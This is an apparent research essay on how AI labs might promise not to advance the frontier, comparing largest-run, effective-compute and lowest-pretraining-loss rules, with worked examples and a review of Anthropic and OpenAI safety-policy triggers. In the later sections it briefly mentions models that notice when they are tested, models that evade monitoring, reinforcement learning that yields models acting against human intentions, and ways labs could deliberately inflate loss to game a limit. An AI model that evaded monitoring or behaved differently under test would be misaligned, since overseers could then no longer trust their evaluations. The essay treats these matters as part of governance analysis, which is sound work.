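Suppose a lab trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and promises never to use more. If its algorithms become six times as efficient each year, it has 36 times as much effective compute after two years, so its new model is as good as one that would have taken 3.6×10^27 FLOP with the original methods. For comparison, Nesov expects the large run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 to take about 1.5×10^27 FLOP.

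The estimates by Ho and colleagues can also be roughly converted into capability. On their scale, better methods add about 0.3 units a year at constant compute, or about 0.6 over two years, which is close to the 0.56 difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The two-year estimate ranges from 0.2 to 1.0 units, and even the lower end exceeds the difference they measured between GPT-4o and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

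Whether the lab has also advanced the frontier depends on its rivals. If they improve their methods at the same rate and also enlarge their runs by 4.1 times a year, a trend that Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, then after two years they will have about 17 times as much effective compute as the lab that kept its run the same size. That lab's model will be far behind the best of its time, even though it is far better than anything available two years earlier. General progress in algorithms, which every lab shares, therefore doesn't by itself invalidate the largest-run rule.

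A private lead in algorithms does. A lab with a smaller run comes out ahead in effective compute when

m_lab / m_rival > C_rival / C_lab

where m is each developer's multiplier over the same reference method and C is its training compute. A lab whose run is a third as large as its rival's needs a method three times as good. At sixfold a year that corresponds to a lead of about seven months, and at threefold to exactly a year. Neither is implausible for a lab that keeps its best methods to itself.

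The rule is even less effective if every lab adopts it. The largest run then stops growing, so no lab breaks the rule or counts as having advanced the frontier. The frontier still advances, because better algorithms give every lab 36 times as much effective compute after two years.

Legislators who set fixed compute thresholds face a similar problem. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would have to keep lowering a threshold as dangerous models needed less compute, until those models needed only clusters too small to monitor. It gives a range of 3- to 60-fold a year for published estimates of algorithmic progress. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25. If algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, that tenfold cut offsets about fifteen months of it.

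### Whether the gains continue at constant compute

The 36-fold calculation assumes that a lab which stops enlarging its runs will benefit from new methods as much as labs did when their runs were growing. If the gains depend on scale, it will benefit less. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing compute, rather than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms. An old discovery becomes more valuable as runs grow, and the increase looks like a series of new discoveries.

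*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show how a larger training run could inflate the efficiency gain a lab reports. A lab trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3×10^25. From its old scaling curve, it estimates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so it reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3. But part of that gain exists only because the run was larger. To exclude that part, the lab would have to train a model with the new methods and the old 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would have needed 2.5×10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5.

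Over two years, those figures compound to about 6 instead of 11. Davidson expects the real bias to be small, because labs probably compare their methods every few months, and their runs do not grow much in that time. The correction is much larger for comparisons that span a decade, like the one between LSTMs and modern Transformers.

A lab limited to 10^26 FLOP could still do runs far larger than those in which Gundlach and colleagues found the gains to be modest, so any method that helps only in large runs would mostly help this lab too. The lab would lose only the further growth in the multiplier that still larger runs would have brought. That loss could easily reduce the yearly gain from sixfold to fourfold, which makes 16 times after two years instead of 36, but it's unlikely to eliminate the gain. Anthropic's models of 2026 are direct evidence that capability can keep rising below 10^26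 FLOP.

### Why compute still matters

Chips still matter. Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Under that model, doubling research compute speeds up progress by 37 percent with the same amount of labour. A lab with few chips would struggle to find a sixfold improvement every year on its own.

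New methods also tend to favour the lab with the most chips. Suppose a method with a multiplier of 3 becomes public. A lab whose largest possible run is 10^25 FLOP can now get the equivalent of 3×10^25 and train models that only larger labs could train before. A lab that can run 10^26 FLOP gets the equivalent of 3×10^26, and if nobody has trained at that level before, it is the first to find out what such a model can do. If the multiplier grows with scale, the larger lab also gains proportionally more. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a mixture-of-experts design has a multiplier of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4 in one of 10^25. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large amounts of compute more than smaller developers.

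These arguments are a good reply to the claim that algorithms have made compute irrelevant, but a weaker defence of the largest-run rule. The second argument supports the rule as long as competing labs have similar methods, since the lab with the smaller run will then normally have the weaker model. The first argument counts against the rule, which limits the size of a single run but not the amount of research. A lab could own more chips than any competitor, use most of them for experiments, keep the resulting methods secret and train every model with slightly less compute than the reference run. It would be following the rule and would still be the lab most likely to have the best model.

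## Effective compute and how it is calculated

A lab with good secret methods can obey the largest-run rule and still have the best model. One repair is to compare effective compute instead of training compute. Under the repaired rule, a lab that starts a run r at time t complies if

C_eff(r) ≤ C_eff,ref(t)

where C_eff(r) is the run's effective compute and C_eff,ref(t) is the highest effective compute of any run that a developer has completed by then.

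Suppose Lab A trains a model with 2×10^26 FLOP using the reference method. That method has a multiplier of 1, so Lab A's effective compute is also 2×10^26 FLOP. Lab B uses 8×10^25 FLOP, but its method has a multiplier of 3, so its effective compute is 2.4×10^26 FLOP. Lab B used less than half as much training compute as Lab A, but its effective compute is 20 percent higher. If Lab A's run is the largest so far, Lab B breaks the repaired rule, which counts effective compute, even though it obeys the original rule, which counts only training compute.

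That is the result the adjustment should give. But the measurement of the multiplier of 3 is much less certain than a count of operations.

### Reading effective compute off a scaling curve

The calculation has four steps. The constants below are invented, but they have the form that real scaling laws take.

1. Choose a reference method, train models of several sizes with it, and measure each model's pretraining loss on the same held-out text.

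2. Fit the scaling law L(C) = E + (C₀ / C)^α to the results. Say this gives E = 1.2, α = 0.05 and C₀ = 9.54×10^17 FLOP. The reference method then reaches a loss of 1.700 with 10^24 FLOP and 1.597 with 10^26.

3. Train the new model and measure its loss on the same text. Lab B's model has a loss of 1.5802.

4. Find the compute at which the reference curve reaches that loss. Solving the scaling law for C gives

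C_eff = C₀ / (L − E)^(1/α)

For Lab B, L − E is 0.3802. Raising that to the 20th power gives about 4×10^-9, and dividing C₀ by it gives 2.4×10^26 FLOP. This is three times the compute Lab B used, so Lab B's multiplier is 3. Lab A's model has a loss of 1.5836, so the formula gives an effective compute of 2×10^26 FLOP.

The two losses differ by less than 0.004. Because α is small, the exponent 1/α is large, so a 1 percent error in L − E changes the effective compute by about 20 percent, enough to account for Lab B's entire lead.

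The reference curve is another source of error. A lab is unlikely to use 10^26 FLOP on an outdated method just to measure one more point on the curve, so it will usually fit the curve to smaller runs and extend it. Suppose Lab B has reference runs only between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The three curves in the table agree at both ends of that range and differ by less than 0.002 inside it, so Lab B could hardly tell which one is right.

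| E | α | Loss at 10^23 FLOP | Lab B's effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.042 | 1.7616 | 1.9×10^26 |
| 1.2 | 0.050 | 1.7610 | 2.4×10^26 |
| 1.3 | 0.061 | 1.7602 | 3.5×10^26 |

Lab B is just below Lab A's 2×10^26 on the first curve and complies with the repaired rule, but it exceeds the limit by almost 75% on the third curve.

### How scale and baseline change the multiplier

Even with perfect measurements, the multiplier can depend on the size of the run. Suppose the curve for Lab B's method is steeper than the reference method's, with an exponent of 0.06 instead of 0.05, and E is the same for both.

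| Lab B's training compute | Compute the reference method would need | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.2×10^24 | 1.2 |
| 10^25 | 2.0×10^25 | 2.0 |
| 8×10^25 | 2.4×10^26 | 3.0 |
| 10^27 | 5.0×10^27 | 5.0 |

The multiplier rises by 58 percent with each tenfold increase in Lab B's own compute. (The same exponents gave 47 percent earlier because that figure was for each tenfold increase in the reference method's compute.)

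Two labs can therefore each conclude that they are in second place. Lab B might measure its multiplier in a test run of 10^25 FLOP, which takes far less compute than a comparison at full size. It finds a multiplier of 2, applies it to its run of 8×10^25 FLOP and gets an effective compute of 1.6×10^26, less than Lab A's 2×10^26. Lab A tests Lab B's finished model and estimates its effective compute at 2.4×10^26, more than its own. Each lab thinks it can train a larger model without passing the other. Lab B would calculate that it could use up to 10^26 FLOP. Its multiplier at that size is really about 3.1, so the new model would have an effective compute of 3.1×10^26, about one and a half times Lab A's.

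In that case Lab B has made a mistake. But the labs can also disagree when neither has made one, because a model's effective compute, unlike its training compute, can vary with the test used to measure it. If Lab B trained mostly on code, its model might match a reference run of 2.4×10^26 on code but only one of 1.6×10^26 on ordinary prose. If Lab A then compares the two labs' models on code and Lab B compares them on prose, each will correctly find that its own model is second.

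Changing the reference method causes fewer problems. If both labs measure loss on the same text and read their effective compute off the same curve, the model with the lower loss always has more effective compute, whichever method produced the curve, but the size of its lead changes. In this example, a fourfold rise on the reference curve is only a 3.2-fold rise on Lab B's steeper one. This matters little for the repaired rule, which depends only on which number is larger, but it matters for any policy that takes effect when effective compute has risen by a set factor. If a company replaced the reference method with Lab B's, its models would need a 5.3-fold rise on the old scale to reach a fourfold threshold.

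### Small models trained for a long time

There is also some disagreement about what effective compute means. The calculation above starts from the finished model's own result. The alternative is to measure a method's multiplier once, in runs that divide compute well between parameters and text, and apply it to the training compute of every later run. The two approaches give similar answers for models near the Chinchilla ratio of twenty tokens per parameter, but different answers for small models that developers "overtrain", using far more text than that ratio suggests.

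Suppose a lab trains three models with the reference method, so the multiplier is 1 throughout.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 290 billion | 96 billion | 870 billion |
| Training tokens | 5.8 trillion | 52 trillion | 17 trillion |
| Training compute | 10^25 | 3×10^25 | 9×10^25 |
| Effective compute by multiplying | 10^25 | 3×10^25 | 9×10^25 |
| Effective compute from the result | 10^25 | about 10^25 | 9×10^25 |

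The second model performs about as well as the first, although it took three times the compute. Suppose a safety policy requires new tests whenever effective compute is four times that of the previous model. A lab that calculates effective compute by multiplying will find two threefold increases and never run the tests, while a lab that infers it from results will find no change and then a ninefold increase. Comparing each model with the last one tested removes most of this problem.

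Multiplying creates a different loophole in the repaired rule. If the second model holds the record, multiplication puts the limit at 3×10^25. Another lab could then use the same method and compute at a better ratio, and its model would outperform the record holder while still complying. A rule meant to limit capability should therefore use the result.

### The first triggers for safety tests

Companies have used effective compute mainly to decide when to test their own models for dangerous abilities. This is easier than comparing rivals, because a company has its own loss curves and training records.

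In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. It planned to measure this by tracking how capabilities scaled, for example through the loss on a set of test text. It promised to run its tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

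The factor of four was part of a safety margin. Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning about a factor of six in effective compute before a model became dangerous. A model that just avoided setting off the warning could have four times the effective compute by the next test, but it would still be a factor of 1.5 short of the dangerous level, so Anthropic could pause before reaching that level. The policy also allowed for stricter intervals later, such as a test at every doubling.

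OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December and used a smaller increase as a trigger for testing. OpenAI would test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled or there had been a "major algorithmic breakthrough". The framework did not define effective compute. Under the usual definition, a breakthrough in training methods would already raise effective compute and would not need separate mention. OpenAI may have meant something closer to training compute, or it may have wanted to cover breakthroughs whose effect it could not yet measure.

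### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, while the first version of its policy was in force. Anthropic said the model was more capable than Claude 3 Opus but had not reached the fourfold increase in effective compute that required the full round of tests. Yet the score on Anthropic's internal test of agentic coding rose from 38 percent for Claude 3 Opus to 64 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In this test, a model has to understand an open-source project and make a change, such as fixing a bug, from a description in ordinary language. The odds of success almost tripled, from about 0.6 to 1.8.

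Part of the explanation may be that a fourfold increase is large. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, four times the training compute corresponds to about 0.23 units, which is more than the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A trigger set at a fourfold increase can therefore miss the difference between one leading model and the next.

Alternatively, most of the gain may have come from post-training, which a measure based on pretraining loss does not capture. A change in the training text could have had a similar effect by improving the model's code much more than its average loss on other material.

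Overtraining complicates the comparison but doesn't explain Sonnet's improvement in coding. Sonnet was much cheaper to use than Opus, so it was probably a smaller model that Anthropic had trained for longer. If Anthropic calculated effective compute by multiplying, the figure would overstate such a model's gain. Sonnet stayed under the threshold even by that figure, so its gain as measured by loss would have been smaller still, which would make the improvement in coding harder to explain.

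Anthropic had not published the details of its calculation, so outsiders could not tell which of these explanations was right. Post-training seems the most likely, perhaps together with more or better code in the training text, because the gain was so large on one kind of task.

Some people who discussed the release thought that a near doubling on such a relevant test should have been enough to require a full evaluation. One suggested that Anthropic predict scores on its tests for dangerous abilities before training. If a model beat the prediction by 10 percent or more, the company would have to reconsider the prediction method and the threshold. This would have shown how well loss predicted the abilities that mattered.

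The case is stronger evidence against the fourfold trigger than against the repaired rule. The rule allows no increase over the reference, and Anthropic disclosed only that the increase was less than fourfold. If Opus had been the reference and Sonnet had twice its effective compute, Sonnet would have broken the rule. But if the gain came mostly from post-training, Sonnet's effective compute as measured by pretraining loss could have been no higher than Opus's, and Sonnet would then have complied despite being much better at writing software.

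### Fine-tuning on the calendar

Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024. It kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to make the tests thorough. It also dropped the sixfold margin because it did not think evaluation science was good enough to determine how large a margin should be.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gives the fullest definition. A pretrained model has K times the effective compute of a baseline model if it performs as well on relevant tasks as the baseline would if the developer had trained it with K times as much compute. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining by measuring performance on a weighted mix of datasets, such as coding and science, chosen for their relevance to dangerous abilities. That would probably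 have made the measure more sensitive to a jump like Sonnet's, although the result would have depended on the weights. Anthropic called the method an open research question and said it might replace effective compute with a similar measure.

Anthropic's 2023 definition of effective compute included improvements to fine-tuning, but its 2025 definition covered only the pretrained model. A separate trigger covered fine-tuning, better prompts and the software that lets a model act as an agent. It required a full assessment once six months of such improvements had accumulated. Anthropic based this trigger on time because it had no metric for the improvements' effect.

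It did make a guess elsewhere in the same document. To define a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, Anthropic estimated how fast effective compute had grown between 2018 and 2024:

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35 times a year

The three factors are growth in training compute, better algorithms, and post-training. Anthropic took the first two from published research and described the third as an informal estimate. At their combined rate, effective compute would grow about 1,000-fold in two years, and the same growth in one year would count as a dramatic acceleration.

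At a growth rate of 3 times a year, six months of post-training improvements are worth a factor of about 1.7, well below the fourfold trigger. Without post-training, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year (4.2 × 2.8), so it rises fourfold in a little under seven months. On Anthropic's own guess, then, the two triggers would have come at similar intervals, and the six-month rule would usually have caught post-training gains while they were still modest. The rule's weakness is that its interval stays the same even if post-training speeds up.

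Version 2.2 also nearly made effective compute a limit on training. If a model required the stricter ASL-3 security standard and Anthropic had not yet put that standard in place, the company would not train another model of comparable or greater capability, which it defined as "1x or more in Effective Compute". It would monitor each new model during pretraining and pause training if the model reached that level.

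This has almost the same form as the repaired rule, with one of Anthropic's own models in place of the world's largest run. It also shows that a lab enforcing such a limit has to keep measuring effective compute as the model trains and be prepared to stop, because it can only forecast the effective compute of a planned run. Anthropic could compare the two models because it had both. A lab that promised to stay behind a competitor would have to make the same comparison with a model whose training it could not see.

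### The policies in 2026

Neither company now appears to use a fixed rise in effective compute as a trigger.

OpenAI changed its approach first, in April 2025, when its current *Preparedness Framework* replaced the beta version. Under the new framework, OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, any agent that substantially extends what AI can do, and smaller updates or distilled models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. The rules on when to test do not mention a doubling of effective compute. OpenAI revised the framework partly because advances in reasoning could now unlock new abilities with less training than before. A trigger based on the amount of training would be more likely to miss those advances.

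Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was revising the framework again in August 2026. But in September OpenAI was still classifying models by what they could do. Its *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, because with suitable tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. That requirement would apply whether or not effective compute had doubled.

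Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), in effect since July, has no fourfold trigger. Instead, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. It does not give a metric for that judgment.

The 2026 policy still uses effective compute, but mainly to illustrate what doubling the rate of progress would mean. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold, and a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold scaleup. The threshold itself refers to progress in overall capabilities, and Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to make measurable.

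## Pretraining loss as a substitute for effective compute

Much of the uncertainty in effective compute comes from the reference curve, which labs usually have to extrapolate. A rule that only compares two models can do without the curve, because the model with the lower loss on a given text always has more effective compute. A lab could simply promise not to go below the lowest loss so far. In symbols, a lab that trains a model r at time t complies if

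L(r) ≥ L_ref(t)

where L(r) is the model's pretraining loss and L_ref(t) is the lowest loss that any developer's model has reached on the same text by then.

Loss falls when a lab uses more compute or finds a better method, so the rule covers both without the lab having to reveal its method, training compute or multiplier. In the earlier example, Lab B's loss was 1.5802 and Lab A's was 1.5836, so Lab B correctly counts as breaking the rule.

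Loss is also a fairly good guide to what models can do. Research on earlier language models found that it predicted their behaviour better than model size or training compute did. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that loss measures next-token prediction rather than success at tasks, but finds that it still correlates remarkably well with how good models seem in practice.

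### Pachocki's proposal

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use such figures to set shared limits. He reported them as log perplexity, which equals the loss. Publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he thought shared safety measures were needed urgently enough to justify that. The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on Anthropic's reply.

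| Model | Log perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 |

The numbers are low because OpenAI measured them on computer code, which is more predictable than prose. In the range at the bottom of the table, a model's predictions would be about as uncertain, on average, as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

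Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better prediction, so a measure based on perplexity could serve as a shared benchmark for general intelligence. He doesn't know which capabilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and he warns that developers may not be testing for them. He also expects today's methods of checking alignment to become less reliable, and models to notice more often when they are being tested.

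Pachocki's answer is a set of "common limits". Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misconduct in the reasoning a model writes down. Further limits would follow, and all of them would be based on perplexity "and other measurements", which he did not specify.

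Pachocki's limit is stricter than a promise not to go below the lowest loss yet reached. His limit would stay in place until safety research caught up, whereas the lowest loss drops whenever any developer trains a better model. But a lab could adopt the lowest-loss rule without waiting for an agreement.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki acknowledges four difficulties, including that labs' figures are hard to compare, that loss leaves out progress made after pretraining, and that a given loss does not correspond to any particular test of what a model can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, similarly remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

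The fourth difficulty is that nobody knows the floor, E, in the scaling law. If the exponent α is 0.1, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 14 times as much effective compute with a floor of 0.5, but about 110 times as much with a floor of 0.6. This uncertainty matters when setting a fixed limit, but it doesn't affect the lowest-loss rule, which only compares two losses.

### How fast loss is falling

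METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of OpenAI's figures two days later. The figures covered 13 models, all measured on the same held-out set from OpenAI's codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that the trend accelerated sevenfold in February 2026, from about 0.022 a year to about 0.156. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of their fit, so this finding does not depend on it.

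The rate strongly affects how soon a limit would take effect. OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at 0.156 a year, but would need almost three years at 0.022 a year.

The recent rate may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that most of the break has a simple explanation, which METR should have included. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, which left time for one or more larger runs on hardware that OpenAI had previously been unable to use well.

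If gw is right, part of the fall since February should be attributed to earlier years. At METR's rates, log perplexity fell by about 0.04 in the two years before the break and 0.12 in the nine months after it. The average over the whole period is about 0.06 a year, and at that rate OpenAI would need about a year to get from 0.76 to 0.70. The average rate seems safer to plan with than the recent one, although it leaves out any lasting acceleration from AI's growing role in research.

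The break is also puzzling because capability indexes such as the ECI don't show one. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible reason that METR researchers suggested on December 5. Models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and loss wouldn't reflect such differences because it measures one prediction at a time. If models improved mostly by making better use of long answers until 2025, and mostly through better pretraining in 2026, capability could have risen steadily while loss barely changed at first and then dropped. METR presented this as a hypothesis, in a note that had received less review than its usual reports.

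OpenAI's method of measurement may also explain part of the curve's shape. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's point that developers have trained recent models with more emphasis on code, so a test on code could exaggerate their general progress. OpenAI also acknowledged that its held-out set was small.

Some evidence counts against Ord's explanation. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a mixture of other material. Losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and the main finding was about the same for each. However, results on individual datasets agreed less well, and OpenAI used only one. OpenAI's models may also have changed their emphasis more than these 19 did.

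A change of tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, could have affected the earlier part of the curve. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 per new token equals 0.859 per old token, and its improvement over GPT-4 is about 0.05 instead of less than 0.01. Loss would then have fallen faster before 2026 than the curve shows, and the later acceleration would have been less than sevenfold. But a switch in 2024 can't explain the steep fall in 2026.

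### Comparing labs that use different tokenizers

The same problem is larger when the models come from different companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token of Anthropic's models. Shorter tokens are easier to predict on average. For example, once a model has seen the first half of a long word, the second half is often nearly certain.

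Suppose two labs test their models on the same million bytes of text. (In plain English text, a byte is usually one character.)

| | Lab C | Lab D |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250,000 | 320,000 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Total loss | 200,000 | 208,000 |
| Loss per byte | 0.200 | 0.208 |

Lab D has the worse model, since its total loss on the text is 4 percent higher than Lab C's. It seems far ahead per token, where it has already passed Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70, because its tokens are shorter. With Lab C's longer tokens, the same total would come to 0.83 per token.

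The total is the right thing to compare because it measures how well the model predicts the whole text. The probability a model gives to a text is the product of the probabilities it gives to the tokens, so the negative logarithms add up. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains the same sum as the number of bits needed to store the text with the model's help, once the logarithms are in base 2. Dividing by the number of bytes gives a figure that labs with different tokenizers can compare:

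loss per byte = loss per token × tokens / bytes

Several OpenAI employees responded to the objection about tokenizers by saying that the adjustment was easy and that Pachocki had not yet made a specific proposal. The arithmetic is easy, and Ivanov made this kind of adjustment for all 19 models. But comparing losses also requires both labs to use the same text, which OpenAI and Anthropic have not done.

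Kaplan published Anthropic's curve twelve days after Pachocki's essay. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it runs from the first Claude to the company's latest internal models. Each company measured loss on its own code, so the heights of the two curves are not comparable. oaoage reports that the slopes are comparable, but this is only roughly true while the units differ. If Lab C's and Lab D's models improve by the same amount per byte, the fall per token will be 22 percent smaller at Lab D. The curves can reliably show their shape, such as whether loss began to fall faster at some point.

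Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set. The third party would have to keep the text out of every lab's training data, because a model predicts text it was trained on far too well. Ivanov avoided this problem by using only text from after all the models' knowledge cutoffs. A permanent rule would need new text periodically, and labs would have to keep their old pretrained models so that the third party could measure the record again on it.

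The mixture of text would still affect the result, as it did when Lab A and Lab B compared their models on code and on prose. The third party would also have to fix how much preceding text a model sees before each prediction, because more context usually makes prediction easier. Finally, labs would have to agree on when pretraining ends. Otherwise, a lab could continue pretraining after the test and report the higher loss from the earlier version.

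### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed the publication of OpenAI's data and called loss an excellent research tool, but he had three objections to using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) describes the objections in detail.

First, pretraining loss does not reflect improvements from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss could therefore stop a less capable model before a more capable one, as it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the reasoning model o3. Pachocki had acknowledged this gap, and Larsen and colleagues reply that it makes a limit on loss incomplete but not harmful. They still consider it serious, because today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher.

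Ivanov tried to estimate the size of the gap by fitting an equation that predicts a reasoning model's ECI score from its release date and the loss of its pretrained base. He used 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and the equation explained 90 percent of the variation in their scores. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best models with public weights. So about 52 percent of that progress (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent) would have continued at constant loss.

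Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result applies to the leading labs. The slowdown could be smaller, because labs would put more effort into whatever remained unrestricted. Developers of open models may also learn from the outputs of the leading closed models, so some of their gains at constant loss might not be available to a leading lab. The exact figure is therefore doubtful, but a limit on loss seems unlikely to come close to stopping progress.

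Kaplan's second objection is that labs could easily worsen a model's pretraining loss without making it less capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be highly capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text with a Z in it, because it gives that letter a probability of zero.

A lab could also raise the loss more subtly, by training a model to give one common token, such as a line break, a thousandth of the probability it should have. The loss on that token would rise by ln 1000, or about 6.9. If the token makes up 2 percent of the test text, the average loss would rise by about 0.14, so a model with a loss of 0.70 would appear to have a loss of 0.84. The lab could probably undo the change later with a little more training.

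Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out abilities that the lab had hidden. They expect this to expose blatant cheating. Cases are harder to judge when a lab has a legitimate reason for a change that raises the model's loss. The lab might train the model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words instead of continuing a text.

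In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman thought a lab could surely raise its loss while hardly affecting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim granted that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be easy, but thought most other plausible measures were easier to manipulate. Gaming is a smaller problem for a voluntary promise than for a law, because a lab that wants to deceive people can also misreport its compute. But under the lowest-loss rule, a developer could also loosen the limit for everyone by training a model heavily on text resembling the test and setting an artificially low record.

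The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A lab that can no longer improve its pretrained model has a reason to build many more of these environments quickly.

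This is the best of the three objections because it suggests that the limit could make models more dangerous, not just fail to slow their development. Larsen and colleagues answer that a limit on loss would create a standard, and developers could add limits on post-training to it. That is reasonable if the additions come soon. Until then, the risk depends on how much the limit would speed up labs' expansion of reinforcement learning, which nobody has measured.

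Labs would also keep improving their pretraining methods while the limit held. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions this as another of Anthropic's concerns. A lab could use all the improvements at once when the limit was relaxed, or another developer could steal them. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on research compute partly for this reason. Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every way of slowing AI leaves something unused that labs could exploit later, and that the delay is still worthwhile unless the later catch-up does more harm than the extra time does good. They judge a limit on loss "good, but less good than other pacing proposals", and would like it much better if it came with a limit on new pretraining methods.

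Alongside loss, Kaplan wants developers to track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Lowest loss compared with largest run

For pretraining alone, a rule against reaching a lower loss than the lowest so far is better than a rule against training runs larger than the largest so far. If labs apply it honestly, a lab with good secret methods can't have the best pretrained model while complying. A lab also gains nothing by splitting a run into stages or using another company's larger model as a teacher, because only the final loss counts. The rule also avoids most disputes about how to count synthetic text, merged models and low-precision arithmetic.

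The rule is harder to apply, though. As with a limit on effective compute, a lab would have to keep measuring during training and be prepared to stop. It would also need to know its rivals' losses, which are even harder to find out than their compute. Outsiders can estimate compute from chips and training time, but they need the pretrained model itself to measure pretraining loss. Customers of a closed lab normally get only the version after post-training. Ivanov could measure the loss of the 19 models he studied because their weights were public. For the leading closed models, the rule would work only if the labs gave a third party access or ran an agreed test themselves.

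A more basic weakness is that pretraining loss can't account for reinforcement learning, which a cumulative count of compute can include. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, although OpenAI released it almost three years later, and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between to post-training and reasoning. GPT-5.2 had a higher loss than GPT-4.5, so it would have complied with the lowest-loss rule despite being far more capable than either older model.

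If a lab wants its promise not to advance the frontier to be effective, it should therefore keep its pretraining loss no lower than the lowest so far and its cumulative compute, including reinforcement learning, no higher than the reference run's. The loss limit accounts for better pretraining methods, and the compute limit at least restricts how much reinforcement learning the lab can add. Neither limit would stop the lab from getting more capability out of the same amount of reinforcement learning.

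## Reinforcement learning after pretraining

A lab can improve its models through reinforcement learning without setting a record for pretraining loss or total compute. This is relevant to the second premise, that more capable models need larger runs. Since late 2024, reinforcement learning has produced some of the largest gains in capability, at first using a very small share of training compute.

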